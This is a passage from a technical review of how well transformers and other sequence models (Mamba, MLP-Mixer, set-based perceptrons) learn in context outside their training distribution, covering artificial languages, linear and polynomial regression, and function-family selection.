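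The improvement was sudden and depended on attention. Baherwani and colleagues took the first saved version of a model that could do the task and copied only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the gain, which suggests that a transformer needs luck or size to find the right tokens to attend to.

They also compared architectures on two artificial tasks. In the first, a sequence starts with $S$ random bits $x$ and continues with $S$ more, given by

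$$x' = Ax \bmod 2.$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ selects a few of the original bits, usually three, and the new bit records whether their sum is odd or even. Only the transformer and MLP-Mixer made real progress with $S = 16$, and only MLP-Mixer did with $S = 32$. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned mixing of positions that doesn't depend on the tokens. Mamba, xLSTM, Gated DeltaNet, RWKV and a linear RNN failed at both lengths.

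The second task uses cellular automata. Each cell in a row takes its next value from a table indexed by the cell and its two neighbours. When training includes several tables, the model must infer from earlier rows which one is in use. Here the transformer reached a lower training loss than all the other architectures, including MLP-Mixer, which has to learn the same three-cell window separately at every position.

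The experiment shows how easily each architecture finds a pattern during training, but it did not test generalisation to new rules. The matrix $A$ and the list of tables stay fixed throughout a training run, and the results are training losses. Even with many tables, a model only has to recognise which familiar one is in use, as Gibson and colleagues' memorising circuit did with Markov chains. The results are still relevant to what each architecture tends to learn, though Baherwani and colleagues caution that their patterns depend on position and that induction heads, which depend on content, may behave differently.

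### Unseen image data sets and the size of the state

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested networks on image data sets that were absent from training. This is a harder test than using held-out Omniglot characters, which still resemble the ones in training. They turned one data set into a very large number of training tasks by mixing the pixels of its images with a different random linear transformation for each task and shuffling the labels, so a network couldn't rely on knowing what a handwritten digit looks like. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, whereas networks trained on enough tasks acquired a general procedure for learning from labelled examples, which also worked on the unseen data sets.

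When Kirsch and colleagues compared architectures, the size of a model's state was a better predictor of how well it learned from context than its number of weights. A transformer's state includes everything it has stored about the prompt. Giving an LSTM and a transformer the same number of weights tends to leave the LSTM with a smaller state, because doubling an LSTM's width doubles its state but roughly quadruples its weights.

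The finding fits the earlier argument that new content takes more memory because a network can't determine in advance which features of a scrambled image will matter, so it has to store more of each example. That explanation works less well for the Omniglot test, where the image encoder has already learned useful features.

### New languages from a familiar generator

In the tests so far, the model predicts a single label. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can learn a small artificial language from sample strings. A randomly generated machine with 4 to 12 states defines each language. In each state, the machine emits one of up to four equally likely symbols, and that symbol determines the next state. If "a" leads to a state that allows only "c", then "b" cannot come next, however common it is elsewhere. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings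 from one language, about 382 symbols in total on average, and the model predicts each next symbol.

The machines used for testing are different from those used for training. Akyürek and colleagues counted how often the model's most likely symbol was one the language allowed. They also measured the total variation distance between the model's probabilities $p$ and the true ones $q$,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |p(x) - q(x)|,$$

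which is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Transformers did clearly better than the other nine architectures on both measures, across training sets of very different sizes. The others were an LSTM, RWKV, Mamba, GLA (a gated linear-attention model), RetNet, the Linear Transformer (which drops the softmax), S4, H3 and Hyena. Until the training set was very large, most of them did worse than a simple program that finds earlier occurrences of the last symbol or two and counts what came next. The architectures differed much less on associative recall, which all of them except S4 learned with 5,000 training examples. A model can evidently look up a single item and still be poor at combining many observations into a set of probabilities.

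No architecture managed the task with one layer. As Akyürek and colleagues added layers, transformers kept improving, while the other models began to overfit, matching the training languages more closely without doing better on new ones.

This is the strongest evidence so far for a transformer advantage on new material, but the test languages are new only in a limited sense. The same procedure generates the training and test languages from the same 18 symbols, so a model trained on an unlimited supply of these languages would face no change of distribution in the test. The experiment measures how many languages a model must see before it handles others of the same kind. Akyürek and colleagues left open the question of generalisation to other distributions.

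One trained transformer had attention heads that attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. The paper calls these "n-gram heads", and they are a longer-range version of an induction head. The model's predictions were closer to those of a counting program that uses the last two symbols (a distance of 0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36). They were closer still (0.16) when a small network learned how to weigh such counts. So the transformer doesn't seem to reconstruct the hidden machine, and it would probably do poorly on a language in which the next symbol depends on something much further back.

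Other architectures can use this mechanism too. Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into recurrent and convolutional models, which then did better on the new languages. The heads also helped with ordinary text. In models with 340 million parameters, they lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 6.7 percent. At least part of the gap therefore comes from a missing lookup component that designers can add. However, a recurrent model with these heads no longer relies only on its fixed-size state, because it also needs a searchable record of the sequences it has seen.

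### Patterns that don't carry over

In all of these tests, the model can apply a procedure that was useful in training. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang changed the procedure or the places where it applies, and their transformers mostly failed.

Wibisono and Wang's simplest experiment uses sequences of the form *abca*, in which the last token repeats the first, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens. If every token had come first in some training sequence, transformers that encode position completed new combinations perfectly. But accuracy fell to zero, with one layer and with five, on sequences that began with tokens that had never come first in training. The transformers failed to copy these tokens even though they had occurred in the middle of training sequences, a situation that resembles Mr. Bucket's. With only 20 tokens, a network can easily learn which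 ones are allowed at the end, so the result may not extend to models trained on more varied data.

A second experiment changes the pattern between training and testing. Every training sequence consists of three blocks in which the third token repeats the first, as in *aba cdc efe*. The test prompt is *abb cdd ef*, where the third token repeats the second, so the correct answer based on the examples is *f*. The transformers almost never gave that answer.

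Wibisono and Wang conclude that in-context learning fails here whatever the architecture. They support this with a theorem that a large enough model which encodes position and reaches the lowest possible loss will answer *e*. Taken literally, this is too strong. A predictor that repeats the second token if the first block did so, and otherwise repeats the first, makes the same predictions as the ordinary rule on every training sequence. It therefore has the same loss, but it answers *f*. The conclusion needs a further assumption, such as a preference for simpler rules. That assumption is reasonable, but the experiments trained only transformers, so they don't show whether other architectures would do better or worse.

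The result changes when training includes both patterns. In a related experiment, half the training sequences repeated the first token of each block and half repeated the second. A five-layer transformer learned to tell from the first block which rule applied, and completed the second block correctly 97 to 98 percent of the time. A one-layer transformer did so about half the time. So the prompt can select between two rules the model has already learned, which is much easier than teaching it a rule that its training never required.

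A third experiment tests word pairs in positions where they did not occur during training. Each training sentence has six words. The first and last form a pair, such as a country and its capital, and the four between them are unrelated. The prompt instead lists pairs side by side, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo Italy". The theory predicts that the model will answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", because the sixth word was always the partner of the first in training. The tests used abstract tokens instead of names, and the transformers' accuracy was at most 1 percent.

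One of these experiments does include a model without attention. Wibisono and Wang trained a five-layer transformer and a much older model, the continuous bag of words, on the same artificial corpus. The older model predicts a missing word by adding up the embeddings of the other words in the sentence, ignoring their order. In the corpus, a capital could appear anywhere relative to its country, but a country's three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country's name. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for prompts with one to five example pairs.

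| Task and model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, bag of words | 81 | 82 | 78 | 73 | 65 |
| Capitals, transformer | 0 | 15 | 34 | 22 | 7 |
| Codes, bag of words | 15 | 38 | 59 | 71 | 79 |
| Codes, transformer | 100 | 77 | 78 | 97 | 99 |

Both models' training data included the pairs, so only the format of the prompt was new. The transformer did very well when the prompt used the same word order as the training sentences, with each code right after its country. When the training sentences had no fixed order, the model that ignores order was far more accurate than the transformer, even though it has no attention and can't copy from a particular position.

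## Regression with inputs and coefficients outside the trained range

In the tests with characters and words, the model could usually copy the right answer from the prompt. In regression, the answer is a number that usually isn't in the prompt, so an induction head can't supply it and the model has to calculate it. Regression also suits tests far from the training data because the experimenter always knows the correct answer.

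### Least squares as the standard

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* gives each prompt its own hidden vector $w$ of 20 coefficients. It draws these coefficients, and the 20 coordinates of every input, from a bell curve centred on 0. The model receives pairs $(x_i, w^\top x_i)$ and predicts $w^\top x$ for a new $x$. The labels contain no noise, so each pair is a linear equation in 20 unknowns. Twenty pairs determine $w$, so with 20 or more, ordinary least squares predicts every label exactly.

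The 12-layer transformer came close to this standard. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, its squared error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. It can't have reached this accuracy by recalling a similar $w$ from training, because even the best match among the 32 million in its training data would leave an error of about 0.2.

Least squares stays exact when the inputs or coefficients leave the training range, because 20 independent linear equations still have one solution. A trained model is not guaranteed to stay accurate there, because low training loss requires it to match least squares only on prompts that could appear in training.

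Some changes to the inputs hardly affected the transformer's accuracy. When the example inputs all shared one pattern of plus and minus signs and the query had another, its error after 40 example pairs was 0.004. When all the inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error was 0.00057. On the harder shifts, larger transformers usually had much lower error than smaller ones, even when their error on ordinary prompts was hardly lower.

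Changes of scale had less even effects. The table gives the squared error after 40 pairs as a percentage of the mean square of the labels, so always answering zero scores 100. (The published figures don't adjust for the size of the labels, which changes with the scale.)

| Scale factor | Coefficients scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.1 | 270 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
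| 2 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 6.4 |

Scaling the coefficients hardly affects the transformer's performance, but scaling the inputs does. The transformer does worst on small inputs, where it is less accurate than a model that always predicts zero. The 20-dimensional training inputs nearly always have a length of around 4.5, so training almost never includes inputs as short as 1.5 or as long as 13.

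### Why the spread of the inputs matters

A very simple learning rule shows how a model can tolerate new coefficients but not new inputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, write out an attention layer without softmax whose prediction equals one step of gradient descent, starting from coefficients of zero. With step size $\eta$ and $n$ examples, the prediction is

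$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x \;=\; \eta\, w^\top S x, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .$$

For the training inputs above, $S$ approaches the identity matrix as the number of examples grows, so $\eta = 1$ gives the right answer. Tripling only the coefficients or only the query triples both the prediction and the target. But tripling the example inputs multiplies $S$ by 9, which makes the prediction 9 times too large. Training has fixed $\eta$ for one spread of inputs, whereas least squares computes the spread from each prompt.

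*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that trained transformers without softmax tolerate new tasks and unusual queries, but not a change in the distribution of the example inputs. Large transformers with the usual nonlinear parts were more robust in the paper's experiments, so they must use a better method.

Transformers still don't perform least squares regression. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a transformer on inputs from one 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, then tested it on inputs from the whole space, which were strictly outside the training support. The transformer failed, while least squares worked as well as before. In the earlier experiment, narrowing the inputs to a subspace did no harm, so it matters whether the test inputs are narrower or broader than the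 training inputs.

This failure probably has little to do with attention. A transformer multiplies each input by a learned matrix. If every training input is zero in some direction, training gives no information about the weights for that direction, so they keep their random starting values, or shrink if the training method shrinks all weights. Any network with a learned first layer has the same problem. Hill and colleagues also confined the coefficients to a subspace and found much the same failure. In that case, half of every training input never affected a label, so the model learned to ignore that half.

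### Transformers against set-based perceptrons

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested whether transformers handle such shifts better than the set-based perceptron, a simpler design that averages over the examples. They moved the means of the ten input coordinates from 0 to 2 or 4. On unshifted prompts, both designs learned in context, and the transformer followed least squares more closely. At a shift of 2, the transformer's performance declined less. At a shift of 4, both failed.

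The formula for the single gradient step shows roughly how severe these shifts are. When every input coordinate has mean $\mu$, the matrix $S$ approaches $I + \mu^2 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ten ones. Along that vector, $S$ stretches by $1 + 10\mu^2$, which is 41 for a shift of 2 and 161 for a shift of 4. A step size suited to the training inputs would overshoot by those factors. The mean square of the labels also grows, to 5 and 17 times its usual value, so raw errors would rise that much even if relative accuracy stayed the same.

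*Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* used the same two shifts and found that which of the two designs performs better can reverse. Without a shift, a set-based perceptron (also called DeepSet) and a transformer both performed about as well as least squares on prompts of the trained length. At a shift of 2, the transformer was closer to least squares on short prompts but lost this advantage as the prompts got longer. At a shift of 4, the perceptron performed better at every prompt length.

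The paper blames positional encodings. The order of the examples carries no information in this task, so a good model $M$ should satisfy

$$M(p) = M(\pi(p))$$

for every prompt $p$ and every reordering $\pi$ of its examples. The perceptron does this by construction. A transformer that encodes positions can treat the third example differently from the thirtieth, and has to learn not to. When the experimenters gave every position the same encoding, the transformer outperformed both the ordinary transformer and the perceptron under the shifts, and stayed competitive with least squares.

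This is good evidence that positional encodings hurt performance on this task, but weaker evidence that some models generalise because they are insensitive to order. The modified transformer beat the perceptron, even though the perceptron is completely insensitive to order and the transformer only partly so, because each token still attends only to the tokens before it. A language model also could not simply ignore order, since the meaning of a sentence depends on it.

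Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, compared ordinary multilayer perceptrons, which take in the whole prompt at once, with MLP-Mixers and transformers trained using equal amounts of computation. With enough computation, all three came close to the best possible error on linear regression from the training distribution. The ordinary perceptrons failed once prompts had more than 26 examples, but the Mixers did not.

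They also trained on a limited pool of coefficient vectors and tested on new ones, which is out of distribution but within the support. All three designs memorised small pools and generalised from large ones. The transformer needed a somewhat smaller pool to generalise, which is the kind of advantage the conjecture about transformers predicts.

The architectures ranked differently outside the trained range. Tong and Pehlevan tested this with tasks from psychology that depend on relations between points, rather than with regression. In one task, most points cluster together and the model must pick the odd one out. In testing, they placed the odd point further away than it had ever been in training, which should make the choice easier. Perceptrons generalised better than transformers, and the transformer was the only model whose score for the odd point didn't rise with that point's distance.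 In another task, the model must find the match to a sample. Perceptrons did well with points at new distances from the centre, but no model did well when the test points were scrambled.

### A collapse just outside the trained range

Naim and colleagues studied the failure in a much simpler setting, polynomials in one variable with degrees from 1 to 6. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line $a + bx$, which two examples determine. For training, they drew all inputs and coefficients from uniform distributions between −1 and 1. Unlike a bell curve, these distributions have strict limits, so a coefficient of 1.1 could not occur in training.

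They distinguish two kinds of in-context learning. It is *in-distribution* if the model predicts accurately for functions and inputs from the training distributions, and *distribution-independent* if the model predicts accurately for any polynomial of the given degree and any query, from any examples that determine the polynomial. Polynomial regression, which is least squares applied to powers of $x$, is capable of distribution-independent learning, but the transformers were capable only of in-distribution learning.

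In the main test, the coefficients ranged from $-\sigma$ to $\sigma$, while the inputs stayed as in training. For straight lines, the 12-layer transformer's mean squared error was $9 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\sigma = 1$, 0.04 at $\sigma = 2$ and 27.06 at $\sigma = 10$. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, a standard method that fits a curve to the same examples, had an error of 0.0023 at $\sigma = 10$.

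Part of the transformer's rise comes from the larger targets. If slope and intercept are both uniform between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, the mean square of the target is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a+bx)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma^2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{9}.$$

The table divides each error by this amount, so a model that always predicts zero would score 1. The last column gives results for a set-based perceptron that Naim and colleagues trained on the same task.

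| $\sigma$ | Mean square of target | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | Set-based perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 0.00005 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 0.39 | 0.00006 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 21.8 | 0.48 | 0.00005 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 0.61 | 0.00005 | 0.94 |

The transformer's raw error rises by a factor of about three million between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$. The larger targets explain a factor of 100, leaving a factor of about 30,000. (The published normalised error at $\sigma = 10$ is 0.65, presumably because it uses the functions the test happened to draw.) Kernel ridge regression doesn't get worse relative to the size of the targets, since its predictions are proportional to the labels.

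Most of the relative change comes at the very edge of the training range, where the transformer's relative error grows about a thousandfold between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. "Collapse" is a fair word for this loss of precision, but the predictions are still useful at $\sigma = 2$, with a typical error of about 15 percent of a typical target. At $\sigma = 10$, the typical error reaches 78 percent.

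This looks worse than the mild effect of tripled coefficients in the 20-dimensional experiment, perhaps because the training distributions differed. Bell curves occasionally produce very large labels, so the transformer in that experiment was trained on some. In the uniform case, no training label exceeded 2.

### The output bound and the attention bottleneck

Naim and colleagues propose two causes in the architecture. One is the normalisation layer at the end of the network, just before the model reads out its prediction. It rescales the final vector $z$, which has $d$ entries, as

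$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mathrm{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z) + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. However large $z$ is, the fraction has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, so

$$\|\mathrm{LN}(z)\| \le \max_k|\gamma_k|\,\sqrt{d} + \|\beta\|.$$

The readout is a continuous function of this vector, so there is a number $B$ such that the prediction lies between $-B$ and $B$ for every possible prompt. A sloping line leaves any such range when $x is large enough, so no model with this final layer can have distribution-independent in-context learning over all inputs. In the experiments, the predictions flattened out at fixed values as the query grew.

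The proof is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than it seems. It doesn't involve attention, so it applies equally to an LSTM or a Mamba model that ends in a normalisation layer. It also doesn't determine the size of $B$, and a very large $B$ would not hurt performance in any realistic test.

When Naim and colleagues removed the layer from a trained model, the error jumped to 434 even at $\sigma = 1$, because the readout had been trained on normalised vectors. For a fairer test, they trained a new model without the layer. Its error was $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\sigma = 1$, slightly better than the original, but 0.63 at $\sigma = 3$ and 35.98 at $\sigma = 10$. The new model's predictions had no fixed limit, but they still grew more slowly than the labels in the prompt.

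In another test, a transformer trained on inputs between 0 and 1 did much worse on inputs between −1 and 0. The two ranges have the same magnitudes, so a limit on the size of the output can't explain the drop.

The other proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few tokens. If one token's score exceeds all others by $\Delta$, every other token gets at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times as much attention. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of tokens that the query attends to as $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the share of token $j$. As they moved the query further from the trained range, the average in the first layer fell to about 1.8. They also prove that, for a very large query $x$, the output of a simplified single attention layer is

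$$x\,a_p + b_\pm + o(1),$$

where $a_p$ depends on the weights and the number of tokens $p$ but not on the examples. Only $b_\pm$ depends on them, and $o(1)$ stands for a remainder that vanishes as $x$ grows. A correct rule would take the slope of the line from the examples.

Attention does concentrate, but the evidence that this causes the main failure is weak. Naim and colleagues measured the concentration while moving the query, whereas the errors in the table come from larger coefficients. Spreading attention more evenly in a trained model didn't restore accuracy. Neither did training new models with flatter attention, attention without softmax, or three other variants, whose errors at $\sigma = 10$ ranged from 28 to 37.5. The failure is also not peculiar to transformers, since the set-based perceptron, which has neither attention nor a final normalisation layer, did worse than the transformer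 at every scale.

### What made the models more robust

Naim and colleagues avoided the failure by building the right fitting rule into a model. A transformer turns the inputs into features without seeing any labels, and an exact ridge regression then fits the labels to the features, so multiplying all the labels by 10 must multiply the prediction by 10. The error relative to the target stayed near 0.002 from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 10$. However, the designer has to know in advance which fitting rule the task needs, and in-context learning is appealing because it removes that requirement.

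Training on a wider range, with inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10, also reduced the raw error at $\sigma = 10$, from 27.06 to 0.49, or about 1 percent of the target's mean square. But it raised the error at $\sigma = 1$ to 0.13, or 29 percent. The training loss measures absolute error, so large targets dominate it and training does little to reduce errors on small ones. A model trained on the range from −100 to 100 had errors above 2,000 at every scale tested, although all the test prompts could have appeared in its training.

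What a model is trained to compute may matter more than the range it is trained on. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) found that multiplying the hidden coefficients by 10 raised a 12-layer transformer's error by a factor of $10^8$, only a factor of 100 of which is due to the larger targets. A gated convolutional network lost 10,000 times less accuracy under such shifts. But Liu and colleagues trained the transformer to give the final answer, whereas they trained the convolutional network to carry out gradient-descent steps and then applied that network repeatedly.

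Part of the reason is architectural, since Liu and colleagues prove that one layer of softmax attention can't multiply two numbers exactly. Attention without softmax can, and it also learned accurate gradient-descent steps with their training method. But when Naim and colleagues trained it to give final answers, it failed like the others. Being able to represent the right algorithm was evidently not enough for the model to learn it through ordinary training.

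### Where recurrent models enter the comparison

These experiments compare transformers with perceptrons, convolutional networks or classical statistical methods, and none includes an LSTM, a GRU or Mamba. They can therefore show that transformers fail, but not that state-space models would do better.

*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a transformer, Mamba and S4, each with about 9.5 million parameters and trained on linear functions of 20 coordinates. The training inputs varied much more in some randomly chosen directions than in others. On prompts no longer than those in training, Mamba and the transformer both stayed close to least squares on the training distribution and on several others. S4 did much worse on all of them, including the training distribution.

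This is the most relevant evidence on regression, and it shows no advantage for transformers over Mamba. It shows a large difference between two state-space models, Mamba and S4. Grazzi and colleagues suspect that S4 does badly because its update, unlike Mamba's, doesn't depend on the current token.

When Grazzi and colleagues trained Mamba and the transformer on unskewed inputs, both still did well on prompts from the training distribution but became less robust to shifts. If anything, the comparison favored the transformer, which had no positional encodings. The comparison's main weakness is that it used only three training runs per architecture.

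Theory also suggests that Mamba and transformers should behave similarly. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) shows that trained Mamba builds up an estimate of $w$ in its state, one example at a time, and that its loss matches that of transformers. The single gradient step described earlier also fits in a fixed-size state, because the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ takes only 20 numbers for 20 coordinates. A step size learned from the training inputs would be as wrong for rescaled inputs in Mamba as in a transformer.

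Mamba may have an advantage when only some of the examples are abnormal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, analyse a one-layer Mamba on a task with two classes, not on regression. Some examples in each prompt are outliers: an extra pattern shifts the input, and the label is random. In the final prediction, the gates multiply the contribution of example $i$ by

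$$G_i = s(u^\top p_i)\prod_{j=i+1}^{l+1}\big(1 - s(u^\top p_j)\big),$$

where $p_i$ combines the input and label of example $i$, $u$ is a learned vector, $s$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and position $l+1$ holds the query. If training makes $s(u^\top p_i)$ nearly 0 for outliers, an outlier contributes almost nothing, and the factor $1 - s$ leaves the earlier examples intact. Ordinary examples lose influence with distance from the query.

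Li and colleagues prove that Mamba can tolerate a share of outliers close to 100 percent, while a transformer without softmax needs the share to be below one half. The guarantee depends heavily on training, though. If a fraction $p_a$ of the examples in training prompts are outliers, and training and test prompts contain $l_{tr}$ and $l_{ts}$ examples, the tolerated share is

$$\alpha < \min\left\{1,\; p_a\,\frac{l_{tr}}{l_{ts}}\right\}.$$

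With 60 percent outliers in training and prompts of equal length, the guarantee holds only up to 60 percent outliers. New outliers must also contain a positive combination of patterns from the training outliers, so the result doesn't cover a shift in an entirely new direction.

The transformer in this theory is also a weak baseline, because it has neither softmax nor gates. Mamba had no consistent advantage over standard transformers in the regression tests with dummy examples by Park and colleagues.

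## Regression on kinds of function absent from training

Predicting functions from a family absent from training, such as cubic functions after training on linear ones, is a harder test than predicting functions from a familiar family with new coefficients. A model that does this well has learned a new kind of relation from its prompt. A model might instead rely on selection, in which it finds the familiar family that best fits the examples and then fits a member of it. Both methods give the right answer on prompts from a familiar family, so only an unfamiliar family can show which one the model uses.

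### Selecting among familiar families

Transformers are very good at selecting, from the families of functions they were trained on, the one that fits the examples in a prompt. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of families, with about a billion prompts per model. In one mixture, half the prompts used linear functions of 20 inputs with all coefficients nonzero, and half used linear functions with only two nonzero coefficients. After 16 examples, the model trained on this mixture did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. The single-family models did badly on each other's functions, even though both families are linear.

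The models did much worse on functions outside the mixture. One model, trained on straight lines and cosine waves of a single variable, could fit either. Given a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it predicted reasonably well when one of the two dominated and erratically when both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, which made up less than one in ten million of the training waves. The evidence for these failures consists of plotted curves for selected prompts, which don't show the average error.

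In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined what a transformer does when it fails. They trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and small neural networks, then tested each on the other families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit an ordinary model from the training family to the examples in the prompt. With enough examples, the transformer's error came close to the fitted model's. A transformer trained on linear functions thus treats a quadratic prompt much as linear regression would.

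The error curves show a more specific sign of this. With exactly 20 examples, a linear function of 20 inputs can match every label, even when the labels aren't linear. This usually requires very large coefficients, which make the next prediction inaccurate. The error of linear regression therefore peaks at 20 examples and falls again as more are added. Transformers trained on linear or quadratic functions showed the same peak when tested on another family of functions. A model that was learning the true function from the prompt would not be expected to get worse at exactly that point.

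Wang and colleagues then trained one transformer on all three families and tested it on four others: square roots, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and neural networks with a different nonlinearity. Its error on each was close to that of the best of the three specialists, which was always the one trained on neural networks. That family is flexible enough to approximate the other functions, so a model can do fairly well on a new kind of function by approximating it with a kind it already learned.

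### The low-test-error preference

Wang and colleagues call this behaviour a "low-test-error preference": the model prefers the training function with the lowest error on the examples in the prompt. Their theorem covers a mixture of linear tasks with noisy labels. Let $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ be the shares of two tasks in training, and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ and $\tilde\pi_\beta$ their weights in the prediction once the model has read the prompt. Then

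$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp\big(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w\big).$$

The term $\Psi_\mu$ is positive if the inputs in the prompt look more like those of task $\alpha$. By the theorem, under mild conditions, $\Psi_w$ is at least zero if task $\alpha$ has the lower squared error on the examples.

The simplest case has one fixed function per task and the same inputs for both tasks. If $E_\alpha$ and $E_\beta$ are the two functions' total squared errors on the prompt and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, then $\Psi_w = (E_\beta - E_\alpha)/2\sigma^2$. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$, the tasks are equally common in training, and the average squared error is 5.0 for $\alpha$ and 5.4 for $\beta$. Neither function fits, since the right one would have an average squared error of about 1. But the odds in favour of $\alpha$ are $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, after 10 examples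 and about 3,000 to 1 after 40. More examples make the model more confident in a wrong function, just as more tosses of a fair coin did for the model trained on two biased coins.

The theorem describes the ideal predictor for the training mixture and does not involve attention. Wang and colleagues checked it numerically using the exact formula for that predictor instead of a trained network. Any architecture that fits such a mixture closely enough should therefore show the same preference. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* takes the familiar split of a model's error into distance from the ideal predictor and uncertainty that no model can remove, and applies it to mixtures of task types.

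### New labels for a familiar function

Language models can classify sentences when the prompt replaces "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this without learning a new task, by combining two familiar steps. It identifies which example resembles the query, then copies that example's label.

In an artificial test, a hidden linear function sorts the inputs into a few classes, and a random shift, constant within each prompt, determines which label vector stands for each class. With about 50 examples in the prompt, the query's label has almost certainly appeared among them. Transformers trained on shifts from 100 to 200 or from 100 to 1,000 failed on label vectors they had never seen. One trained on shifts from 100 to 2,000 succeeded, even on shifts above 3,000. But when the hidden function became quadratic, the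 wider range of labels no longer helped, although the right label was still in the prompt.

So copying a new label and learning a new function are separate abilities, and success at the first is poor evidence of the second. The earlier experiments with handwritten characters require only the first, since the model can succeed by matching a drawing and copying its label.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-3-8B, a 2024 language model. The model had to sort random words into ten classes defined by a random linear function of their embeddings, and it did little better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same word–label pairs. A GPT-2 model trained on the sorting task learned it, so transformers can learn the task. But the task is very unnatural, and the result may not hold for larger or newer models.

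### How much of the task space training has to cover

The positive results mostly concern new members of a family of functions seen in training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), every task is a linear function of ten inputs with a coefficient vector of unit length, so the tasks form the surface of a sphere. The model trains only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole and can be tested on any task, including those near the opposite pole.

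Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks inside the cap. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well over the whole sphere. The threshold stayed near 120° for transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers and for different numbers of inputs. Noisy labels raised it to about 135°.

A 120° cap covers 75 percent of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94 percent in ten. So although the threshold angle stays the same, the share of tasks that training must include rises with the number of inputs.

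Even so, some of the models did better outside the cap than the ideal predictor for their training data would. With noisy labels, that predictor can only converge to the closest task inside the cap. For a cap of 120° and a test task at 175°, the closest task is 55° away, which gives a squared error of $2 - 2\cos 55^\circ \approx 0.85$, not counting noise, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The transformers had low error on that test task, and those trained on caps of 45° or more beat the ideal predictor near the opposite pole. They generalised because they had not fitted the limits of the training distribution exactly.

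The number of different training tasks mattered too. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. The models memorised when trained on few tasks, generalised inside the cap when trained on many similar tasks, and generalised everywhere when trained on many varied tasks. The researchers found comparable thresholds for classification and for small neural networks. In each case the test functions belonged to the same family as the training functions, so the results don't conflict with the failures on new families.

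### A task between two trained directions

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove when a single attention layer without softmax can generalise to tasks that have zero probability in training. The layer has the weights that minimise the training loss.

Suppose each task is a function of two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which we can represent as a point $(w_1, w_2)$ in the plane. Half the training tasks lie on the horizontal axis, so that only $x_1$ matters, and half lie on the vertical axis, so that only $x_2$ matters. The test task is $(3, 4)$, which lies between the axes and so could not occur in training.

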